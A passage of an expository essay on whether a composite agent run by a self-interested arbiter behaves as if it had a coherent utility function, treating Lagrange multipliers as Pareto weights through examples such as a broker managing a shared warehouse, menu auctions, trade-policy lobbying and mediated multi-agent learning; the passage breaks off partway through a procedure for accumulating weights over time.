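# Does a composite agent run by a self-interested arbiter have a coherent utility function?

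## The question and the ideas it needs

A composite agent is a system of several goal-directed parts whose joint choices look to an outside observer like the choices of one agent. Examples include a household and a company with its departments. In a smaller example, a bakery and a brewery own a warehouse together and hire a broker to decide its use each year because they disagree about it. The broker's commission depends on the decision, and either owner can leave and rent storage elsewhere. A neighbour who sees only what happens to the building might treat the decisions as those of a single agent and try to work out what that agent wants.

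The bakery and the brewery are the *components* of this composite (forum writers usually say "subagents"). Each has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes it prefers. The broker is the *arbiter*, the party that makes the composite's choices and enforces its deals, and this arbiter has a goal of its own. A component's *outside option* is the utility it gets if it refuses the arbiter's deal. Suppose there are four possible uses of the building, with these invented utilities:

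| Use | Bakery | Brewery | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill it with flour | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Split it | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Fill it with malt | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Let it to a stranger | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose each owner's outside option is worth 4. The brewery would walk out if the broker chose flour, and the bakery would walk out if the broker chose malt. That leaves splitting and letting, and the broker lets the building because that pays the broker more. The next year, rents in town go up and the bakery's outside option drops to 1. The bakery will now accept malt, which earns the broker the most, so the broker switches to malt.

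Nobody's goals have changed, and the same four uses are physically possible. A *revealed preference* is a ranking that an observer infers from which option somebody takes when others are available. The neighbour would infer a preference for letting over malt from the first year, but for malt over letting from the second.

An outcome lies on the *Pareto frontier* if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. In the first year, letting the building is not on the owners' frontier, since both of them would rather split it. It is on the frontier if the broker counts as a third party, because splitting the building would deprive the broker of income.

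### When choices fit one ranking

An agent satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference if, once it has chosen x from a menu containing y, it never chooses y from a menu containing x. An agent that chooses letting from a menu of splitting, letting and malt, but switches to malt when splitting is removed, breaks the axiom because letting is still available. No strict ranking of the three options produces both choices.

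The choices about the warehouse also break the axiom if the neighbour lists all four uses as the menu in both years. A neighbour who knew what the owners would accept would list only splitting and letting for the first year, and would add malt for the second. On those menus, the choices fit a single ranking, which is the broker's.

Theorists disagree about how much such a ranking explains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choices, though some have recently defended the view that preferences are nothing more than choices, at least for empirical economics. The two views may not often lead to different conclusions about one person, but they can for a composite, because a ranking might fit the building's history without anybody holding it.

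The weak axiom, as used here, deals with sure outcomes. For choices that involve chance, the standard conditions are the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) states them in plain words. Let p, q and r be lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with their probabilities.

- Completeness: for any p and q, either p is at least as good as q or q is at least as good as p.
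- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q better than r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q, and some other gamble between them is worse than q.
- Independence: if p is better than q, then mixing each of them with the same r in the same proportion leaves p's mixture better.

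An agent whose preferences meet all four acts as if it had a function U over outcomes and ranked lotteries by the expected value U(p) = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ), where outcome xᵢ has probability pᵢ. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, so aU + b represents the same preferences for any a > 0 and any b. Here, "coherent" means that the agent acts this way with the same function in every choice problem.

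The numbers in the table are of this kind. The bakery's 10, 6 and 2 mean that it is indifferent between splitting the building for sure and tossing a coin between flour and malt. They do not show how *much* the bakery wants anything. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that the cube of U ranks the lotteries in the same order (for positive U). They add that the theorem singles out U only because U keeps the expected-value form. So even if the composite were perfectly coherent, the neighbour would learn about its attitudes to risk, but nothing about the strength of its desires or anyone's welfare.

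Completeness is the axiom that groups most obviously have trouble satisfying. Two owners who each hold a veto may have no joint view on how flour compares with malt, and simply keep whatever they have. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires a view on every pair of options. The more common requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Richard Jeffrey, is that it should be possible to fill in the gaps without violating the other axioms.

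### Harsanyi's theorem

If a composite is coherent, its function cannot be just anything. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the result that most later discussion starts from. It has four premises:

- every component satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms;
- the composite satisfies them as well;
- the composite respects unanimity: if every component finds p at least as good as q, and at least one finds it better, the composite prefers p, and if all are indifferent so is the composite (the Pareto condition);
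- everybody works with the same probabilities.

The composite's function W is therefore a weighted sum of the components' functions, W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b, with fixed positive weights. The weight aᵢ is component i's Pareto weight. If the only requirement is that the composite be indifferent whenever every component is, W is still a weighted sum, but some weights may be zero or negative.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example to show where the addition comes from. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Each person's utility runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. The composite's utility runs from 0 for two coconuts to 1 for two bananas. The problem is to find x, the composite's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

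In one coin toss, either Ann gets her apple and Bob his strawberry, or both get coconuts. In a second, either Ann gets her apple and Bob gets a coconut, or Bob gets his strawberry and Ann gets a coconut. Ann and Bob each have the same chances in both tosses, so by the Pareto condition the composite is indifferent between the tosses. The first toss is worth x/2. Let w be the composite's utility for a banana to Ann and a coconut to Bob, and v its utility for the reverse. Ann's apple with Bob's coconut is then worth aw, and Bob's strawberry with Ann's coconut is worth sv, so the second toss is worth (aw + sv)/2. Hence x = aw + sv. The weights w and v are fixed in the sense that they don't depend on apples or strawberries.

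However, the weights are fixed only relative to a choice of scales. Doubling the numbers for the bakery's utility requires halving its weight. Mongin and Pivato add that the weights need not be unique even once the scales are chosen, for example when two components have identical utilities. A large weight is therefore not by itself a sign of favour.

When the theorem is applied to the broker, no positive weights on the two owners alone can produce the first year's choice of letting, because both owners do better under splitting. If the broker counts as a third component, weights of 10 for the bakery, 1 for the brewery and 20 for the broker do produce it, with letting scoring 135, malt 130, flour 122 and splitting 106. But letting also scores highest under the same weights in the second year, when the broker chose malt. Any fixed weights that put letting strictly ahead of malt will fail to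 produce that second choice. This does not refute Harsanyi's proof, because coherence is one of its premises. The proof gives the form of a composite's utility function if it has one, but does not establish whether a self-interested arbiter produces one.

The premise that the owners share probabilities also matters more than it seems to. Mongin and Pivato consider owners who disagree about the chance of a wet summer and also have different utilities. They use the framework of Leonard Savage, who derived an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of assuming them. If two such owners agree on the ranking of even one pair of prospects, no composite can satisfy both Savage's axioms and the Pareto condition. Counting terms mostly explains why. With two possible summers, the composite's expected utility has two terms, one per summer, while the weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities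 has four, one per owner per summer. The four terms reduce to two for every prospect only if the owners share their probabilities or their utilities, or if one owner's weight is zero.

### Why agent foundations asks

Agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies idealized agents mathematically, took up composite agents because agents often contain other agents. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit gives corporations and states as examples and extends the idea to the competing drives in a human mind or an AI system. He says no good formalism covers both the whole and its parts at once. As a working test, he counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps to predict its behavior.

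Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn a similar test into a formal definition. Anything counts as maximizing a constant utility function, so that description predicts nothing. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes when its circumstances do. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) focuses on the members instead. It pools their probabilities by a weighted formula, and calls the group unanimously compositional if each member expects at least as much welfare under the pooled probabilities as under its own. This resembles an outside option, but a formula does the pooling, so there is no arbiter to take a commission.

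John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) briefly mentions a paid go-between. They argue that subagents with veto power have an incentive to sign contracts that complete the group's preferences, and they remark that a third party could in principle take a share of the gains for arranging such a contract, which they compare to ordinary financial engineering. But they leave the choice of contract as a bargaining problem, and a go-between whose pay depends on the contract has a stake in the outcome.

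### The dispute about merging

The sharpest exchange on the subject followed a 2025 proposal by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI to work independently. Ngo wants a "scale-free" theory, one that applies equally to a mind's parts, a person and a country, and his candidate is *coalitional agency*: agents consist of subagents that both compete and cooperate. He thinks Harsanyi's weighted sum is a poor model of such a coalition. Suppose Alice and Bob each have utility that is linear in cake. A weighted sum gives all the cake to Alice, or all of it to Bob, or else is indifferent about who gets it, in which case the smallest bribe can tip it. They could toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its results, and the loser would have every reason to back out. (Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in the field, rejects the independence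 axiom on related grounds of fairness.)

One commenter thought this was backwards. If two parties merge, their pair of expected utilities should lie on the Pareto frontier, since otherwise some other merger would be better for both. The mergers that reach the frontier are those that build a single expected-utility maximizer with some set of weights, and the parties bargain over which point on the frontier to choose. Where the frontier is curved, the merged agent doesn't need to randomize. Where it is flat, the parties can toss a coin at the start to decide which maximizer to become. Another commenter saw no problem with the cake example. An Alice with truly linear utility should be glad to take slightly more than twice the cake in half of all cases, so the merged agent can give everything to whoever is easier to supply.

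Ngo granted that one spouse acting as dictator, while taking full account of the other's utility, would be on the frontier. But he answered that the other spouse would still refuse, because a dictator, once in charge, has no incentive to keep counting anyone else's utility. People therefore each keep some control and accept some inefficiency in return. If cake went to whichever party was easier to supply, both would exaggerate how hard they are to supply, and whoever discovered that no more cake was coming would defect.

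Another reply was that the parties could jointly supervise building a successor whose program both can inspect. Ngo thought this might work if there is an explicit utility function to write down, though a party could still misrepresent itself beforehand and then find it worthwhile to become what it had pretended to be.

In place of the merged maximizer, Ngo proposes an *incentive-compatible decision procedure*, one that each subagent does best by following honestly. A familiar example is "I cut, you choose". Other procedures might give each subagent its own class of decisions, or let the subagents vote. Ngo admits the drawback that the combined procedure may have no goals anyone could name, even though the subagents have goals. He hopes that elaborate versions, built from markets, auctions and votes, would again behave as if they had beliefs and goals, but he calls the work vague and tentative.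 One critic objected that incentive compatibility is too easy to achieve, since any procedure becomes incentive-compatible once the parties' strategies count as part of it.

The first commenter is right about the geometry if the parties can make a merger binding, but Ngo denies that they can. The warehouse case falls somewhere between these two positions. The broker can decide like a dictator and doesn't care about the owners for their own sake, but it must leave each owner at least as well off as that owner would be outside the arrangement. The broker therefore has a reason to consider the owners' interests, but only enough to keep them from leaving.

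Asking whether such a composite "has a utility function" combines three questions. The first is whether any function fits its choices, and the answer is trivially yes unless something rules out constant functions and the like. The second is whether the function is stable, so that what the neighbour learns in one year still holds after rents have moved. The third is whose function it is, which stays open even when the first two questions have clear answers. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a standard machine-learning design in which an "actor" picks actions to maximize the reward that a "critic" predicts, and the critic's only objective is to predict accurately. Neither component is maximizing the actual reward, but the pair behaves as though it were.

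## The arbiter's problem and its multipliers

The warehouse broker wants the highest commission it can get, but it needs both owners' consent, so its task is a problem of constrained maximization. Let x be a possible choice, such as a use of the building, and let W(x) be the arbiter's own payoff from it. (In Harsanyi's theorem, W stood for the composite's function. From here on it stands for the arbiter's.) Component i gets utility uᵢ(x), and its outside option is worth rᵢ. The arbiter's problem is to

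maximize W(x), subject to uᵢ(x) ≥ rᵢ for every component i.

Each inequality is a *participation constraint*, which requires that a component get at least its outside option. There are no weights in this problem. Once a component gets its outside option, the arbiter gains nothing by giving it more. But the standard method of solving such problems produces a number for each component, and these numbers look a lot like Harsanyi's weights.

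### From multipliers to weights

The method gives each constraint a number λᵢ ≥ 0, its *Lagrange multiplier*, and puts everything into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = W(x) + Σλᵢ(uᵢ(x) − rᵢ).

Suppose that the functions are smooth and that the best choice x\* is not at the edge of what is physically possible. Then, apart from some degenerate cases, there are multipliers for which x\* meets two conditions:

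- The first-order condition is ∇W(x\*) + Σλᵢ∇uᵢ(x\*) = 0, where ∇ stands for the rates of change in every direction. To a first approximation, no small change in x raises or lowers the total W + Σλᵢuᵢ.
- Complementary slackness is λᵢ(uᵢ(x\*) − rᵢ) = 0 for every i. Either component i gets exactly its outside option, or its multiplier is zero.

The first condition is about small changes only. To say more, we need concavity. A function is concave if a blend of two choices is always worth at least the same blend of their values, as happens with diminishing returns. If W and all the uᵢ are concave, then W + Σλᵢuᵢ is concave too, and a concave function that is level at some point has its maximum there. So x\* maximizes

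W(x) + Σλᵢuᵢ(x)

over all the physically possible choices, including those that the components would refuse. This is Harsanyi's formula for a society that includes the arbiter. The arbiter has weight 1 and each component has its multiplier as its Pareto weight.

The converse holds even without concavity. If x\* maximizes the weighted sum, satisfies the constraints and meets complementary slackness, then the arbiter can't do better than x\*. For any other choice x that the components would accept, each term λᵢ(uᵢ(x) − rᵢ) is at least zero, so W(x) ≤ L(x, λ) ≤ L(x\*, λ) = W(x\*).

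The multiplier λᵢ is component i's weight, and it also measures how much payoff the arbiter must give up, at the margin, to keep that component's consent. If the component's outside option improves by a small amount ε, the arbiter's best payoff falls by about λᵢε. The arbiter may give a large weight to a component it cares nothing about and zero weight to one that is easily satisfied.

### Dividing one unit

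Suppose the arbiter divides one unit of some good. Components A and B get shares a and b, the arbiter keeps m = 1 − a − b, and W is simply m. The components have diminishing returns, with utilities √a and √b. The Lagrangian is

1 − a − b + λ_A(√a − r_A) + λ_B(√b − r_B).

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives −1 + λ_A/(2√a) = 0, so λ_A = 2√a. The arbiter gives A no more than it has to, so √a = r_A. Hence a = r_A² and λ_A = 2r_A, and the same holds for B. In the table, B's outside option stays at 0.5 while A's rises.

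| r_A | a | b | m | λ_A | λ_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the composite looks like a utilitarian that counts all three parties equally. An agent that really had those weights would maximize m + √a + √b and keep choosing a = 0.25 however A's outside option changed. The arbiter instead moves to a = 0.36, which scores 1.49 under the old weights, compared with 1.50 for staying at 0.25. No other constant weight for A would help, because a maximizer with a fixed λ_A always chooses a = (λ_A/2)², regardless of A's outside option. Each row therefore requires a different weighted sum.

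In all of these divisions, and whenever m is above zero, A and B would both gain by splitting the arbiter's share. In the first row, each has a utility of 0.5. If they split the arbiter's half equally, each would have half the good and a utility of about 0.71. As with letting the warehouse, the choice therefore violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition if only the components count, but not if the arbiter counts as a third party.

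The multipliers act as Pareto weights within any one problem, provided that the arbiter's utility is included in the sum and the problem is concave. But the outside options determine them, so they can change from one problem to the next, whereas Harsanyi's weights are supposed to be fixed for the composite.

### When the weights don't settle the choice

The square roots also made the example easy by curving the Pareto frontier, so each set of weights picks out exactly one division. The frontier isn't curved in Ngo's example of Alice, Bob and the cake. If we add an arbiter who also likes cake, and all three have utility equal to the amount they get, the arbiter gives Alice r_A and Bob r_B and keeps the rest. Both multipliers are 1, whatever the outside options are.

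With those weights the sum is m + a + b, which equals 1 for every division of the whole cake, so the arbiter's choice maximizes the sum but so does every other division. If Alice's outside option rises from 0.3 to 0.4, her slice grows accordingly and the weights don't change. The weights *support* the choice, meaning that nothing scores higher, but the constraints determine which division the arbiter picks. An observer who knew the weights exactly could predict only that nobody would throw cake away. Nudging the weights to break the tie would give the whole cake to one party, as Ngo objected.

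### Choices that no weights support

Concavity can fail in a more damaging way. Shen, Kübler and Zhou (2026), in *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments*, give a small example with a principal (the arbiter) who must pay an agent over two periods. The principal wants to minimize the total payment c₁ + c₂, where each payment lies between 0 and 1. The agent will take part only if

c₁² + βc₂² ≥ 0.8,

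where β is the weight of the second period. The squares mean that the agent loves risk: a coin toss between 0 and 1 is worth 0.5 to it, and a sure payment of one half only 0.25.

When β = 1, the cheapest sure contract pays everything in one period and costs √0.8, or about 0.894. With a multiplier λ, the weighted sum of the two parties' utilities is −c₁ − c₂ + λ(c₁² + c₂²). This curves upwards in each payment, so for any λ its maximum is at payments of 0 or 1, never at 0.894. With λ = 1, for instance, paying nothing and paying 1 both score 0, while the best sure contract scores about −0.094. The principal's best sure contract therefore doesn't maximize any weighted sum of the two parties' utilities.

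Lotteries fix this. If the principal pays 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, the agent's expected utility is exactly 0.8, and the expected cost is 0.8 instead of 0.894. The multiplier λ = 1 supports this lottery. The *dual problem* also gives a cost of 0.8. It finds the highest value of the Lagrangian for each λ, then takes the λ that makes this value lowest. The dual never understates the arbiter's best payoff. The amount by which it overstates the best payoff without lotteries, here about 0.094, is the *duality gap*.

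The timing of the agent's commitment matters. If β is 0.95, the principal would like to draw the lottery in the first period, which lowers the expected cost to 0.8. But this works only if the agent has agreed to the whole plan before the draw. If the lottery can affect only the second period, the cost is 0.8/0.95, or about 0.842. With β at 0.8, such a lottery does not lower the cost. Shen and colleagues show that a first-period lottery often makes no economic sense. In a model of taxation, for example, it can require the government to make negative transfers that the model forbids.

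The warehouse has a duality gap too, because its four uses can't be blended. In the first year the broker let the building, which gave each owner 5 against an outside option of 4. Neither owner's constraint binds, so complementary slackness would make both multipliers zero. But with zero weights on the owners, the broker would choose malt, so no multipliers satisfy all the conditions. If the bakery would accept lotteries, the broker could offer malt with probability 1/3 and letting with probability 2/3. The bakery's expected utility would be exactly 4, and the broker's would rise from 4 to about 4.33. The bakery's multiplier would then be 1/3, at which malt and letting give the broker's weighted objective the same value.

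Unlike the sure contract in the payment example, letting has weights that support it. When the broker's weight is set to 1, the weights of 10, 1 and 20 from the earlier discussion of Harsanyi become 0.5 for the bakery and 0.05 for the brewery, and letting scores highest. But these weights don't measure how much the broker loses when a party's outside option improves. If the bakery's outside option rose from 4 to 4.1, the broker would lose nothing, although a weight of 0.5 would imply a loss of 0.05. An observer who fitted weights to the first year's decision could therefore badly misinterpret them.

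Allowing lotteries closes the gap but brings back the problem with the cake. Shen and colleagues note that lotteries make a problem convex but not strictly convex, so finding the best policy from the multipliers remains difficult. At λ = 1 in their payment example, every lottery between 0 and 1 has the same score, so only the participation constraint determines the probability of 0.8.

### When every multiplier is 1

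There is an important case in which the weights stay fixed and still do some work. Suppose the arbiter can collect a payment tᵢ from each component, or make one to it if tᵢ is negative, and everybody values money linearly. Component i now gets uᵢ(x) − tᵢ and the arbiter gets W(x) + Σtᵢ. The Lagrangian is

W(x) + Σtᵢ + Σλᵢ(uᵢ(x) − tᵢ − rᵢ).

Raising tᵢ by one unit adds 1 and takes away λᵢ, so at the best choice λᵢ = 1 for every component. The same conclusion follows without any calculus. An arbiter that knows the components' utilities will charge each of them as much as it will bear, tᵢ = uᵢ(x) − rᵢ, and is left with

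W(x) + Σuᵢ(x) − Σrᵢ.

If the outside options don't depend on x, the last term is a constant, so the arbiter chooses the x that maximizes W + Σuᵢ, the total for all the parties. This derivation doesn't require concavity, so it also covers choices from a short list.

We now treat the numbers in the original warehouse table as sums of money. This is an extra assumption, because they were originally utilities describing attitudes to risk. The owners' outside options add up to 8 in the first year and 5 in the second.

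| Use | Total for all three | Broker's income, year 1 | Broker's income, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill it with flour | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Split it | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| Fill it with malt | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| Let it to a stranger | 14 | 6 | 9 |

The broker now chooses malt in both years. In the first year, it charges the brewery 6 and pays the bakery 2 to accept the malt. In the second, the bakery's alternatives are so poor that the broker can charge it 1. The change in rents moves money between the bakery and the broker but doesn't affect the building, and the neighbour sees a composite with a stable preference.

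The weights also affect the decision here, because the total differs from one use to another. With the cake, there was nothing else to decide, because the cake was itself what was being transferred.

### Menu auctions

The arbiter in this derivation makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and keeps the whole surplus. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models the reverse arrangement, in which the components make the offers. Each bidder gives the auctioneer a menu that lists a payment for every action the auctioneer might take. The auctioneer picks the action with the highest total payment after subtracting its own cost, and each bidder pays what it offered for that action. The model is meant to cover government contracts, bribes, lobbying and brokers who serve several clients.

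The main theorem is that in any truthful equilibrium, where every bidder offers a *truthful* menu, the auctioneer's choice maximizes the sum of everybody's payoffs, even though the auctioneer only cares about money. A bidder with a truthful menu settles on a net gain n and offers, for each action, its full value minus n, or nothing if that would be negative. Suppose the auctioneer picks an action that doesn't maximize the total payoff. The bidders' offers for the total-maximizing action are at least its value to them minus their net gains, so the auctioneer would have earned more by choosing it, which is a contradiction.

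Bernheim and Whinston illustrate this with an object in two pieces. Bidder A values the first piece at 6, the second at 5 and both together at 8. Bidder B's values are 5, 6 and 7. The best allocation gives A the first piece and B the second, for a total of 12. The truthful equilibrium produces this allocation, and the auctioneer earns 3. If the auctioneer knew the values and could make the offers, it would sell the pieces to the same bidders and take all 12. Who makes the offers affects how the parties divide the gains, but not who gets each piece.

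However, the same auction has bad equilibria. In one of them, both bidders offer 7 for the whole object and nothing for a single piece. Neither gains by bidding for a piece if the other doesn't. A gets everything, and the total is 8 instead of 12. So side payments and full information among the bidders are not enough to make the composite maximize the total.

Bernheim and Whinston give two reasons to expect the truthful equilibrium anyway. First, whatever the other bidders do, a bidder has a truthful menu among its best replies. Second, if the bidders can talk to each other, only equilibria with truthful payoffs survive, because in any other equilibrium some group of bidders could arrange a change that benefits its members and that none of them would want to abandon. I think the second argument is stronger, because the first doesn't rule out other best replies that serve the bidder equally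 well.

The auctioneer has reason to prefer the bad equilibrium, where it earns 7 instead of 3. If it could announce beforehand that it would sell only the whole object, competition between A and B would push the price up to 7. An arbiter that sets the rules and also makes the choice may therefore prefer rules that shrink the total.

The weights in a menu auction can also be constant without being 1. Suppose a dollar's worth of effort by bidder i is worth αᵢ dollars to the auctioneer, perhaps because the bidder can easily do it favours. Bernheim and Whinston show that the auctioneer then maximizes Σαᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is bidder i's payoff before any transfers. The weights are exchange rates, so a bidder who can give the auctioneer more value per dollar of effort has more influence for as long as the rates stay the same.

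They apply the model to rival firms that share a marketing agent. Each firm pays the agent a commission on every unit sold, equal to the price minus the cost of making the unit. To earn the most commission, the agent chooses the marketing that maximizes the firms' combined profits at the prices they have set. The firms therefore collude on marketing without any agreement among them. Such arrangements are common. In the 1972 US census of wholesale trade, agents and brokers handled over $85 billion of the $695 billion total.

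### Protection for sale

The best-known application is to trade policy. In *Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman 1992, published in a journal in 1994), industry lobbies offer campaign contributions to politicians who care about their own political welfare. The politicians value both the contributions and the welfare of voters, who may vote them out. In *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, Grossman and Helpman (1995) write the government's objective as total contributions plus *a* times total welfare, where *a* ≥ 0 is a fixed number (unrelated to A's share above).

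If a lobby's contributions are truthful, they equal its members' welfare minus a constant. Substituting this into the objective gives, apart from constants,

(1 + a) × (welfare of organized groups) + a × (welfare of everyone else).

The government behaves like a utilitarian that favors organized groups, giving them weight 1 + a and unorganized groups only a. The a is how much the government already cares about voters. The extra 1 is what the lobby's money buys, and is the same 1 as in the side-payments result.

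Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an empirical study with the same main title, *Protection for Sale*, estimated these weights from American import barriers in 1983. They replaced the menu auction with a bargaining model in which the parties maximize their joint surplus, which gives the same trade policy. They estimated the government's weight on welfare at about 0.98, against 0.02 for contributions. This implies that *a* is about 49, so organized groups would have a weight of 50 and everyone else 49. The 95 percent confidence interval for the welfare weight is 0.97 to 0.99, which puts *a* between about 32 and 99.

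The bias is tiny, but Goldberg and Maggi could reject the hypothesis that the government simply maximized welfare. Adding variables from earlier studies, such as unionization and industry concentration, didn't significantly improve the fit. They note that this is not strictly a test, since they had no well-specified rival model. Their data, which come from a single year, show that a weighted sum can describe a pattern of tariff-like barriers across industries, but not that the weights would have stayed the same if the lobbies' alternatives had changed.

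### What breaks the result

Linear money is the easiest assumption to doubt. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, object that it gives implausible answers about who gets what. A government with efficient ways of moving money would push unorganized groups down to subsistence, while the division among the organized groups would be indeterminate, much like the cake. They therefore let the value of money vary with how much of it a party has, and prove that truthful equilibria are still Pareto efficient for the group that includes the government. But the action now depends on how the payoffs are distributed, so the two have to be worked out together.

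In the square-root example, λ_A = 2√a, the reciprocal of A's marginal utility from the good. The better off A is, the more of the good the arbiter must transfer to raise A's utility by a given amount, and the higher A's weight. Suppose the arbiter can also carry out one of two free projects: one adds 0.10 to A's utility and the other adds 0.11 to B's. Either project lets the arbiter give the component it benefits a smaller share. When both outside options are 0.5, A's project saves the arbiter 0.09 units of the good and B's saves about 0.098, so the arbiter picks B's. If A's outside option rises to 0.6, A's project saves 0.11 and the arbiter switches, even though the projects are the same and transfers are available throughout.

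Limits on payments have a similar effect. If a component has run out of money, the arbiter can't collect any more from it, and its multiplier falls below 1. If the arbiter can't compensate a component, that component's multiplier may rise above 1. Suppose that in the warehouse example the owners can pay the broker but the broker can't pay them. In the first year the bakery refuses malt, and the broker can get at most 6, from either splitting or letting. In the second year the bakery accepts malt, and the broker switches to it. The neighbour again sees an apparent change of mind. Ko, in *Menu auctions with non-transferable utilities and budget constraints*, extends the theory of menu auctions to such limits and finds that truthful equilibria still withstand deals among the bidders, but this doesn't make the weights constant.

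The outside options may also depend on what the arbiter does. Then Σrᵢ is no longer constant, and the arbiter maximizes W(x) + Σuᵢ(x) − Σrᵢ(x), so it gains by making refusal worse for the parties. Suppose the broker could spend 1 to buy up the other storage in town, and this lowered each owner's outside option by 2. The total would fall by 1, but the broker would be 3 better off. The weights on the owners' utilities are still 1, but the composite no longer maximizes the parties' total.

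Two more assumptions are needed. The first is that the arbiter knows the components' utilities. Otherwise it can't tell how much each will accept and has to rely on their reports, and the incentive constraints that keep those reports honest add multipliers of their own. The second is that the deal is binding. If components can leave later, the arbiter has to keep satisfying them, and the multipliers accumulate over time.

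### A mediator that learns its multipliers

In economic models, the multipliers are usually a tool for the theorist. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), a machine-learning system computes and acts on them. Several software agents learn by trial and error to increase their own rewards. At set times, each agent can either act for itself or *commit*, which means letting a mediator act on its behalf. Unlike the broker, this mediator is benevolent and tries to maximize the total reward of the agents that have committed.

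*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier mediator that maximizes the total utility of the agents who delegate to it, provided that none of them does worse than under the actions they originally submitted. This is the arbiter's program with Σuᵢ in place of W. The paper compares it with a mediator that uses the agents who delegate to punish those who don't, which deliberately lowers the outside options. In random games, the punishing mediator did worse as the number of players or actions grew, because punishment hurts everyone unless all the agents delegate at once, and agents that are still learning rarely do.

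Ivanov and colleagues add a second kind of constraint. An agent that commits must expect at least as much as it would get by staying out, and an agent that stays out must not expect more than it would get by committing. They show why this is needed with an example in which three agents hold one unit each, and every unit an agent contributes is doubled and shared equally among the three. A mediator that maximizes the total reward of its members will contribute for any two agents that commit. The third agent then does better by staying out, since it gains 4/3 that way and only 1 by joining. If the mediator instead contributes only three-quarters of the time when two agents have committed, the third agent's gain from staying out falls to 1, and it no longer has a reason to do so.

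The system finds its multipliers by raising the one on an agent's constraint when that agent would do better outside and lowering it when the agent is doing better inside. A higher multiplier makes the mediator give more weight to that agent's reward. In the one-step version of the game with ten agents, the mediator achieved an average reward of 0.005 without constraints and 0.827 with them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

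Ivanov and colleagues write that their mediator in effect optimizes a weighted sum of rewards with "non-stationary weights". Agents outside the coalition get negative weights, because the mediator has to keep them from gaining by free-riding. To make learning easier, the mediator considers only a member's own participation constraint when choosing that member's action, so the weights also depend on whose action it is choosing. So even when the arbiter is benevolent, the need for consent can pull the weights away from the equal ones in its own objective.

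## How the weights change when components can leave

In the problems so far, each component accepts or refuses the arbiter's deal once. A component that can leave at any date compares its outside option with everything it expects to get from that date on if it stays. Whether it accepts today's choice therefore depends on what the arbiter will choose later.

Suppose that the warehouse owners' outside options stay at 4 a year for three years, that leaving is final, and that nobody discounts the future. If each year had to be acceptable on its own, the broker could not store malt, because the bakery gets only 2 from it and would leave. But the broker can store malt in the first year if it lets the building in the next two. The bakery then gets 2 + 5 + 5 = 12, which is what it would get by leaving at the start, and from the second year on it does better by staying. The broker earns 13, compared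 with 12 for letting the building every year. The malt has to come first, because the bakery would leave before a final year of malt. The neighbour sees the broker store malt once and let the building twice, although neither the rents nor anyone's goals have changed.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

The standard tool for choices over time is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of {W(s, a) + βE[V(s′)]}.

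Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows, E is the expected value, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The equation breaks a long plan into one-period problems. At each date the arbiter picks the best action, assuming it will do so again at the next date. This works only if the past alone determines which actions are available now. But the broker's first-year malt is available only because of what the broker will do in years two and three.

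*Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) studies problems of this kind, where the best plan doesn't satisfy the Bellman equation. The best action depends on more than the current situation, and can depend on the whole history of past shocks. The three-year warehouse is a mild case, since the broker would let the building in the later years anyway. In general, the best plan contains promises that the arbiter would ignore if it optimized afresh later.

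### Weights that accumulate

Marcet and Marimon's remedy is to keep a running total of the Lagrange multipliers. At each date t, a component stays only if

u(aₜ) + βu(aₜ₊₁) + β²u(aₜ₊₂) + … ≥ r(sₜ),

where r is now the value of leaving for good (and the left side is an expected value if the future is uncertain). Let βᵗγₜ be the multiplier on this constraint. The utility that the component gets at date 2 helps to satisfy the constraint at date 2. It also helps at dates 0 and 1, because the component was already counting on it then. Collecting every term in the Lagrangian that contains u(a₂) gives

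β²(γ₀ + γ₁ + γ₂)u(a₂).

The component's weight at any date is therefore the sum of all its multipliers up to that date. This leads to a procedure that the arbiter can follow one period at a time:

1. Start with the weights μ = (1, 0, …, 0), which are 1 for the arbiter's own payoff and 0 for every component.
2. At each date, find the action and the multipliers γ on the constraints at that date. Component i's utility counts with weight μᵢ + γᵢ, and γᵢ is zero unless i would otherwise leave.
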